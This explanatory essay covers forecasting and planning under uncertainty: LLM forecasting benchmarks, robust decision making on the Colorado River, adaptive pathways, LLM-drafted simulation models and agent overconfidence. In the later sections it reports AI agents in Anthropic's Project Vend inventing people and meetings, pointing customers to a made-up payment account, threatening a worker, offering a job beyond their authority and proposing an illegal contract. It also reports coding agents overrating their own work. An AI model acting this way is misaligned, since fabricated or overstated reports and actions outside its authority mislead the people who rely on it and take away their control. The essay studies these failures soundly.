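An expected-utility calculation is only as good as its probabilities. Tests on past events can't fully show whether a model can judge the future, because it may have read what happened. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided this problem by using 30 American technology projects that had started after the models' training data ended and were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected the predictions from 31 October to 2 November 2025 and registered them publicly before the results were known.

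The models and the human forecasters all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much money each project had already raised. Each of the 19 models compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers shared the same comparisons, making three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without using any technology, while being filmed.

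The table shows how closely each ranking matched the final one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and random guessing would average 0.

| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | – |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

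The best of 19 models has an advantage over the best of three investors, because a larger group has more chances to include a lucky result. The difference between the two also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). But the average model also did better than the best investor, and choosing the luckiest model can't explain that. In a second test on 26 other projects, the leading models did well again, though not as well as before, and no people took part for comparison. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a score of 0.67, worse than Gemini's alone.

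An investor cares most about finding the few big successes, and the managers did much better at this. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. But two projects account for 78% of the actual top five's total, so this score mostly depends on whether a judge picked both of them.

The tournament also tested only rankings. A ranking is enough to choose between two projects, but the owner can't use it to work out whether the supermarket's chance of opening is above or below 50%. A model can rank events perfectly while giving every one too high a probability.

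### How accurate models' probabilities are

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities given by AI systems and by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

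By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its score doesn't measure how well a single model forecasts from memory.

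The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

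Another objection concerns the market questions, where forecasters are given the current market price. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), calculated that neither superforecasters nor any of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. If that is right, a system can match superforecasters on these questions by copying the market, which doesn't help a supermarket owner whose questions have no market price.

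Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of system matters a great deal.

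The best AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on short-term questions, which is good evidence for using their probabilities in decisions that depend on such questions. But the questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament were about events at most a few months away, while the lease runs for ten years. Nobody can yet have scored ten-year forecasts from these systems.

Choosing between plans also requires conditional forecasts, such as how sales would change if the owner signed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed in the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people.

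Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Shops that take on larger units may do well mainly because successful shops are the ones that expand. The owner needs to know what effect signing would have on her own shop.

### Missing futures and one-off events

The main objection to all this is that the actual future may not be on the list. DeLLMa scales its probabilities to add up to 1, so any state the model leaves out gets a probability of zero. If nobody thinks of a fire, or of the council closing the street for two years, the calculation can't account for them.

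The owner can add a state called "anything else", but she then has to put a value on something she hasn't imagined. She can instead calculate how bad the unlisted futures would have to be to change her decision. If she gives them a 10% probability, the expected gain from the listed futures falls from $11,000 to $9,900, so signing is still worthwhile unless she would lose more than $99,000 on average in the unlisted ones. She may be able to judge whether a loss that large is plausible without naming what would cause it.

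The probabilities may also be arbitrary, because there is no set of identical supermarkets from which to calculate how often each outcome occurs. Some strategy scholars apply Knight's idea of unmeasurable uncertainty to companies, partly because a company's own choices change the outcome. Csaszar and colleagues describe this view and accept that their tournament doesn't refute it. The tournament's Kickstarter projects come with standard information and quick results, and past projects resemble new ones more than one energy crisis resembles another.

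A forecaster's track record partly answers the objection. Each event on a forecasting site may be unique, but people can score a forecaster's probabilities for hundreds of such events and use the scores to judge whether to trust the forecaster on similar questions. The record supports a 40% forecast about next quarter's sales much better than one about the next decade, when deep uncertainty is likely to be greater.

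If the owner leaves out the probabilities, her decision still rests on arbitrary weights, but her staff can't see them and so can't challenge them. When she states a probability, she should also give its source and the probability at which her decision would change, which is 50% in the original example.

Suppose she puts the chance of a supermarket at 20% and her manager puts it at 45%. Signing is the better choice at either figure, so they don't need to agree. If she says 30% and he says 70%, the decision depends on who is right. Averaging their figures would give 50%, which neither of them believes and at which neither choice is better.

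## Choosing a plan that holds up across many futures: robust decision making on the Colorado River

The shop's owner and her manager don't have to agree on whether the chance of a supermarket is 30% or 70% if they can find a lease that suits them both. A lease that the owner can end after three years might work, though the landlord will probably charge more for it.

Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that hold up across many futures when many people disagree about what will happen and a computer can simulate thousands of possibilities. A table with three plans and four futures is enough to show the reasoning.

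### Three plans, four futures

A town needs a new water plant. It can build a large one, a small one, or a staged one, which starts small but has the land and pipes for an extension. The table shows what the town would gain or lose, in millions of dollars. In the shock, its largest employer closes soon after the plant opens. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Shock |
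|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | −40 | 30 | 100 | −60 |
| Small | 20 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
| Staged | 10 | 28 | 75 | 0 |

Someone who expects growth might give the four futures weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The large plant then has an expected value of −4 + 9 + 50 − 6 = 49, just ahead of the staged plant's 46.9. With a more cautious person's weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the staged plant comes first with an expected value of 26.4, and the large plant has 5.

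If the town doesn't want to use weights, it can choose the plan with the best worst case. The large plant's worst result is −60, the staged plant's is 0 and the small plant's is 10, so the town would build the small plant. But this rule doesn't count the gains the town would miss if demand turned out to be high.

Regret, which Shell's planners also estimated, takes both kinds of mistake into account:

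regret(plan, future) = best result in that future − result of the plan in that future

With high demand, the best result is the large plant's 100. The small plant yields 30, so its regret is 100 − 30 = 70. The best results in the other futures are 20, 30 and 10, which gives the following regrets:

| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
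| Large | 60 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Small | 0 | 5 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Staged | 10 | 2 | 25 | 10 | 25 |

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged plant, although it isn't the best plan in any of the four futures.

A weakness of the rule is that an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose a developer offers to turn the site into a warehouse, which would earn 90 if demand for water is low and lose 100 in every other future. The council would never accept, but the offer raises the best result for low demand from 20 to 90. The staged plant's largest regret is now 80 and the small plant's is still 70, so the choice switches to the small plant.

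The table is more useful for showing how far council members can disagree about the probabilities before the choice changes. Suppose they all accept that medium demand has a 30% chance and that low demand and the shock are equally likely. The staged plant then has the highest expected value as long as the chance of high demand is between about 11% and 47%, so a member who puts that chance at 15% and another who puts it at 45% can both vote for the staged plant.

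### How robust decision making works

A real decision may involve dozens of uncertain quantities, so nobody can write out the table by hand. Lempert and Popper trace robust decision making to the early 1990s at RAND, where they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how people could use imperfect computer models to make policy. The method they developed has people propose plans and a computer look for ways to make those plans fail:

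1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available actions, what they can't control and a model that links them. They then propose one or more plans, often starting with the current policy.
2. The computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. (The fixed policy that beat every agent in CEO-Bench had faced only one.)
3. Software searches the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
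4. People revise the plan. They can add actions that limit the damage under those conditions, actions that make the conditions less likely, or signposts that trigger a change of course.
5. They compare what the revised plans cost and what they protect against, then choose one or go round again.

In step 3, called scenario discovery, analysts reduce thousands of simulations to a short description of the conditions under which a plan fails, which a council can then discuss. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The software might find that demand grows by more than 2% a year and the price of electricity doubles in 180 of the futures, and that the plan fails in 150 of those. This description covers 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that fit it. Analysts look for a description that scores well on both measures and is short enough to remember.

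In a scenario workshop, people choose the drivers first and then ask how a plan would do. Robust decision making starts with the plan and uses its failures to determine which scenarios are worth describing. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, stresses that the computation is meant to improve decisions, not predictions. The model still has to predict fairly well how each plan would turn out in a given future. A model that left out leaks would give the town wrong results in every future.

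### 23,508 futures for one river

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between two groups of states, four upstream and three downstream, and a 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres.) Judging by the past century's flows, the river can't reliably provide that much water. Two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have made up the difference.

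In 2010, the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river, began studying how the system would cope up to 2060. RAND joined the team to help identify the system's weaknesses and compare remedies. According to the Bureau's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), the team drew possible river flows from four sources. It combined each sequence of flows with six water demand scenarios and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after the current rules expire in 2026.

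| Source of the river flows | Sequences | Futures (sequences × 6 × 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Records of about the past 100 years | 103 | 1,236 |
| Reconstructed flows for nearly 1,250 years | 1,244 | 14,928 |
| A blend of the reconstruction's wet and dry spells with amounts closer to the records | 500 | 6,000 |
| Climate models | 112 | 1,344 |
| Total | 1,959 | 23,508 |

For each future, a simulation called CRSS calculated month by month how much water 12 reservoirs would hold and how much would go to more than 400 users. The team counted it as a failure if Lake Mead's water level fell below 1,000 feet above sea level in any month, because the lower of southern Nevada's intakes could not pump below that. It also counted it as a failure if the upstream states let less than 75 million acre-feet flow downstream over ten years.

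The team first tested the current policy with no new projects. Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once in 13% of the futures in the period up to 2026, and in 40% between 2041 and 2060. The upstream states' failures rose from 2% to 16% of futures. By the last period, at least 80% of the futures had serious shortages downstream.

Scenario discovery then reduced the thousands of Lake Mead results to two conditions. The lake was in danger if the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. Both had occurred in the historical record, so even a council member who doubted every climate model would have reason to worry about Lake Mead. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, these conditions could arise even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past.

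The upstream states were in danger only under harsher conditions, when average flow fell below about 14 million acre-feet and flow during a drought fell below about 11 million. Those flows appeared only in the projections for a changing climate, so how much to spend on protecting the upstream states depends much more on whether people believe the projections.

### What the remedies could do

The possible remedies included saving water in cities and on farms, reusing wastewater, and removing salt from seawater or groundwater. The people involved in the study grouped them into four portfolios:

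- Portfolio B gave priority to a reliable water supply.
- Portfolio C gave priority to the environment.
- Portfolio A included everything in either B or C.
- Portfolio D included only what B and C had in common, so it had the widest support.

All four portfolios adapted to conditions instead of following a fixed schedule. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set limits, the manager started the next project on the portfolio's list, which ranked projects by how much water they would provide for their cost. The same portfolio could therefore lead to heavy spending in a dry future and very little in a wet one.

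In the futures with declining flows, portfolios A and B protected Lake Mead best, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. Portfolio C cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion, but the lake was critically low more often. Planners can't tell from the simulations alone whether the extra protection is worth the money, and some groups that would have to agree to A found some of its projects unacceptable.

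Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater consistently improved the system. Seawater desalination and storing water underground involved harder trade-offs, and were candidates for futures that needed more investment. All three researchers were part of RAND's team, so they are summarizing their own work.

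Continuing the analysis in 2015, Bloom compared the plans by regret, defined as the extra water per year that a plan would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping the current policy had the highest regret in dry futures, and building everything at once had the highest in wet ones, where money went to water that nobody needed. Plans with triggers were more balanced, but none was best in every future. Cautious triggers saved money but left more regret in the driest futures, while aggressive ones raised the range of possible costs.

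Bloom also turned the results into targets. If the river stayed below its historical average with severe droughts, the states would need to save or add 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030, which is 14% of the 15 million that the 1922 agreement divides among them. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe long-term decline, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade. He found that if the probability of such a decline was around 30%, the projects in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

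By December 2025, the reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty, according to *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025), and the states were still struggling over the rules that would apply after 2026. The analysis had identified dry futures like this one as a risk, so this doesn't show that it was wrong. But the simulated manager started a project as soon as the water fell below the limit, while on the real river seven states with different interests first have to agree that the limit matters and on who will pay.

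### Plans that change on a signal

Adaptive pathways deal more directly with when to act. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed the approach in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* for decisions that people can make in stages. They say a planner should have a long-term vision, commit to near-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones.

Each action works only up to a point. A flood wall, for example, may be high enough until the sea rises by half a metre. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call this limit an adaptation tipping point. They suggest drawing the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and planners must change to another line before reaching it. The map also shows which early choices would cut off later ones, such as building houses on the only site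 for a future barrier.

A well-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. It starts with maintaining and improving the existing defences, and leaves open whether to later upgrade the Thames Barrier or build a new one downstream. The agency monitors the sea level and other signposts, and can make these decisions earlier if the sea rises faster than expected.

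A signpost has to give enough warning for the next action to be ready. Suppose a barrier works until the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build (these numbers are also invented). If the sea is rising by 6 millimetres a year, it will rise 12 centimetres in that time, so work has to begin at 78 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, it will rise 30 centimetres, so work has to begin at 60. If the plan still started work at 78 centimetres in the faster case, the replacement would be 12 years late, because the sea would reach 90 centimetres in 8 years and the replacement takes 20.

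Signposts can also be slow to show which future is unfolding. In Bloom's example, a planner in 2012 gives a 50% chance to declining flows, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to everything else. The river then enters a severe decline. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "everything else" but still can't be sure whether the decline is severe, because a run of dry years fits both remaining possibilities. An early trigger risks paying for projects too soon, but waiting longer risks running out of water before they are ready.

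### Hidden weights and the price of caution

Critics can object that robust decision making doesn't avoid probabilities, because choosing which futures to include implies judgments about how likely they are. As in DeLLMa, leaving a future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If the council leaves high demand out of the town's table, the small plant has the smallest maximum regret, 5 against 10 for the staged plant.

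Averages and percentages are even more sensitive, because they also depend on how many versions of each future the analysts include. On the Colorado, reconstructed flows account for 64% of the 23,508 futures and climate models for 6%. When the Bureau of Reclamation calculated how often the system failed, it therefore resampled the results so that each of the four sources counted equally.

That choice affects how common shortfalls appear. Around 2060, the upstream states fell short in about 1% of the futures based on records or reconstructed flows, in 2% to 8% of those based on the blend, and in 17% to 25% of those based on climate models. The average of the midpoints is 7% if each set of futures gets equal weight and about 3% if every future counts once. The bureau warns readers not to treat its results as probabilities, but "40% of futures" is easy to read as "a 40% chance".

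Defenders can reply that the method mainly describes when a plan fails, and that this description depends much less on these weights. Lake Mead is in danger when the average flow is below 15 million acre-feet and there is a long drought, however many such futures the analysts include. People can then argue about whether those conditions are likely enough to change the decision. This is a good reply to the problem of weights, but it doesn't help with a future that nobody simulated.

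The other objection is that robust plans give up performance. If demand is high, the town earns 25 less from the staged plant than from the large one. Whether that is too much depends on the alternative. Staging lowers the expected value by 2.1, or about 4%, for the person who expects growth, but raises it by 21.4 for the cautious person. When the probabilities come from good records, as with the shop's freezer, there is little reason to give up performance for robustness.

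Adaptive plans can reduce the cost by delaying expensive actions until a signpost shows they are needed. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions falling but stops the cost from getting too high. Flexibility also costs money, though, because the town has to buy land for an extension it may never build.

### Drafting the model with a language model

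Before any of this can start, someone has to turn what farmers, officials and residents say about a problem into a computer model. Pei and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the first draft of that model. In their four-step procedure, the language model lists the parts of the problem, describes the problem from the perspectives of different groups, combines these descriptions into one model and writes it as a Python program. The language model doesn't choose the plan, but existing software can then run the program through many possible futures.

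They used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two invented problems, one about a town that pollutes a lake and one about a wind-power company that bids in an electricity market. For the market problem, they tried both a full description and a brief one. The table shows how many rounds of correction each step needed, averaged over four runs.

| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
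|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Add perspectives | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The lake shows why the corrections matter. Its pollution X changes each year according to

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Xₜ^q / (1 + Xₜ^q) − bXₜ + εₜ

where a is the town's pollution, ε is natural pollution, b is the rate at which the lake cleans itself, and the fraction is pollution that the lake recycles. Above a certain threshold, recycling outpaces cleaning and the lake can't recover. With q at 2, the threshold is about 0.54 if b is 0.42, but only 0.41 if b is 0.35. A lake at 0.5 would therefore recover in one case and keep getting worse in the other.

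Nobody knows b in this problem, so the threshold is uncertain too. In the run that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, the language model first treated the threshold as a constant. A robustness test containing that mistake would use the same threshold in every future and could approve a plan that ruins the lake. The program later searched the wrong range when calculating the threshold, drew natural pollution from a distribution that was written incorrectly, and looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of constants. In the market problem, the program mishandled bids at exactly the market price.

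Some of these errors would not stop a program from running, so people have to look for them. Pei and colleagues checked each draft against a checklist covering its purpose, the things it represented, its goals and uncertainties, the order of events and the groups' perspectives. They then tested whether the program's individual calculations were correct, whether its behavior fit known rules (a ruined lake must stay ruined if nobody intervenes), and whether it gave the expected results in a sample scenario. After the corrections, the lake programs closely matched a standard published version.

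The researchers knew what the finished model should look like and kept correcting the language model until they got it. A real planning team would have no known model to check against. The language model initially identified none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities from the brief market description, and the researchers had to supply the missing details. It also suggested that some supposed constants might shift over the long term. The researchers had it remove this suggestion because it contradicted their description, though in a real project it might have been worth keeping.

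No stakeholders took part, and nobody measured whether the procedure saved time compared with people working alone. An earlier version, *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025), used ChatGPT-5 on the same two problems and found that other common models did slightly worse. Pei and colleagues hope the procedure will let people without modelling experience take part, but someone with that experience still has to notice that the lake's threshold can't be a constant.

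## When a guess about the future is stated as a plan: success estimates and Project Vend

Suppose the shop's agent writes to the owner on a Friday: "The new baker starts delivering on Monday, so sales will be back to normal by March." The agent found the baker online that morning and hasn't contacted him. It has no evidence for the March forecast, only a hopeful guess that better bread will bring customers back. The owner believes the message, cancels her current baker, and has no bread on Monday.

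The agent presented the delivery as arranged when it was only an intention that depended on someone who hadn't agreed to it, and presented the recovery as expected when it was one possible future. If the agent had written "I'd like to try a new baker, whom I haven't asked yet", the owner would have kept the old baker. The error is in the wording, so a guess that turns out wrong isn't necessarily an example of it, and an agent can make it without intending to deceive anyone. It does harm when somebody relies on the statement.

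### How often agents expect to succeed

An agent's estimate of whether it will complete a task is a forecast about its own plan, and researchers can score it as soon as the task ends. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected such estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems whose solutions change about four files on average. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. Another agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success at several points:

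- Before the work began, it could read the code and the description of the problem but couldn't run anything.
- During the work, it saw the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the finished patch. One version of its instructions asked whether the patch was correct, and another told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
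|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, asked if the patch is correct | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but, after reading its own patches, predicted a success rate of 77%. Claude's estimate of 17%, made late in the work, is the only underestimate in the table.

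The estimates barely separated patches that worked from patches that failed, which makes their high averages a bigger problem. For a randomly chosen pair of one working and one failed patch, Claude's estimate after reading the patches was higher for the working one about 55% of the time, and Gemini's about 51%. Guessing would get 50%. Estimates made before the work did slightly better for all three models, although the agent had less information then. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, those differences could be due to chance.

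An agent that always answered "50%" would get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. None of the estimates made before or after the work beat that. The best, from Claude when it looked for bugs, scored 0.26.

Suppose a company accepts every patch that the agent rates at 70% or more and sends the rest to a programmer. Across the three models, 72% of the patches that failed got a rating that high when the agent was asked if they were correct. The company would have accepted most of its broken patches on the agent's rating alone.

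Asking several models doesn't solve this problem. For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed beforehand on whether they would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Confidence during a task, and contracts that can lose money

As the table shows, confidence fell as the agents worked. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop was little help in predicting failure, because confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve.

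In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in several models. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 software tasks with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

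The set-ups may explain the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record and look for signs of confusion. The tasks and most of the models also differed. A supervisor could not have relied on the direction of the change to predict how the task would end in either experiment.

Overconfidence matters more when failure has a price. In another of their experiments, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve a programming task. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth

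p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars on average. A model that puts its chance at 80% expects to earn 60 cents and accepts. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could solve only half of them, so accepting everything earned nothing on average, while a model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would have earned 50 cents per contract.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. Even when an agent weighs costs and benefits carefully, its owner should ask where it gets its probabilities.

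Each model saw the results of its earlier contracts and could have learned from them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Even the models that improved still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Sonnet 3.5 mainly became more cautious and didn't get better at telling which tasks it could do.

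All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may estimate their own success more accurately. Programming tasks also have clear results, because the code either passes the tests or fails, while a flawed plan for a shop can look fine for months.

### A delivery in a blue blazer

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Anthropic's model Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office Slack. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the first phase, covers about a month in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money.

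On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This was impossible because the plan relied on an unchecked assumption that Claudius had a body. Claudius's instructions described it as a digital agent that could have Andon Labs' staff do physical work for it. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

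Claudius then noticed that it was April 1. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where the security team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode and doesn't report that any customer lost anything because of it.

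The day before, Claudius had described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected Claudius, it threatened to look for another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its contract with the company. These were false statements about the past, but plans depended on them. A note such as "restocking agreed with Sarah" would look to any later reader like a supplier's commitment.

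Some of Claudius's more ordinary statements could have done more damage. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

Another plan was realistic but didn't last. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius announced that it would simplify prices and end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The announcement was a fair description of Claudius's intention but not a reliable guide to the shop's policy.

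### The onion contract

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. The business did better, and weeks with losses became rare.

During this phase, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash liked the idea. It had found one supplier that charged $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and another that gave prices only on request. It proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, which it called a "middle estimate". The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay him the difference, and if they cost less, he would pay the shop.

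The $0.65 figure is only the midpoint of one supplier's current prices, but the contract depended on a price months later. The shop would owe $100 if the price in January were $0.90 a pound and receive $60 if it were $0.50. Exact quotes from both suppliers were supposed to determine the contract price, but the message gave the price first and listed getting the quotes as the next step, and neither agent had checked the law.

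According to Anthropic, both agents were ready to go ahead when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach". The shop lost nothing, but only because someone who happened to know about this obscure law was reading the conversation.

The message did include the caveats that the price was an estimate and that the quotes were still to come. But the agents treated both as details to settle later, and the message didn't mention the law. Even when a plan's estimates are honestly labelled, it can fail because of an assumption nobody noticed.

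Claudius did much the same after an employee reported shoplifting. It offered him a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. When another employee objected, it replied that the offer would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

The onion proposal included suppliers, a quantity, a price and a total. Such details make a plan look worked out, but each one can also turn out differently.

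Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how strongly detail can mislead people. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was the choice of 85%. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so it can't be more probable. For any events A and B,

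P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

and judging otherwise is the conjunction fallacy. The students may have thought that "bank teller" meant one who wasn't a feminist. To test this, the researchers had other students rate each statement separately on a scale, where there is no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the longer one as more likely.

The same thing happened with forecasts by professionals. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

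| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Relations suspended | 0.14% |
| Poland invaded and relations suspended | 0.47% |

The averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. Forecasters gave the story with the invasion more than three times the probability of the one without it, although it covers only some of the ways relations could break down. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory answers. People usually encounter scenarios the same way, one at a time, without a shorter version for comparison.

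The invasion gives a forecaster a reason why relations might end, which she may not have thought of on her own, and she can easily imagine what follows. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of a breakdown if there is an invasion, which is fairly high, and don't reduce it enough for the chance that there is no invasion. To use invented figures, if the chance of an invasion were 1% and the chance of a breakdown after one were 40%, the chance of both would be 0.4%, but 40% is the number that comes to mind.

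Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one of these was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above drug addiction. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

Tversky and Kahneman conclude that scenarios help stimulate the imagination and show that something could happen, but can be highly misleading as the main way to judge probability. They add that a plan made of likely steps tends to look more likely to succeed than to fail, because each of the many ways it can fail seems unlikely. The shop's recovery by summer can look too probable for the same reason, as the product rule shows.

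The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors can disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. So it may help the owner to ask, "In how many of 100 shops like this one would all five steps happen?" It is harder to ask this kind of question about a breakdown between two superpowers, because there aren't 100 similar cases.

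Something similar may happen with agents. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution required an exact name it couldn't look up. After the patch was written, an agent using the same model judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution distracts agents from how hard the task is, but the differences they measured are too small to establish this.

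### AI 2027, a scenario that people read as a prediction

People can also mistake a scenario written by people for a prediction when it contains enough detail. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over programming, then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland presented it as a concrete scenario and said they were highly uncertain.

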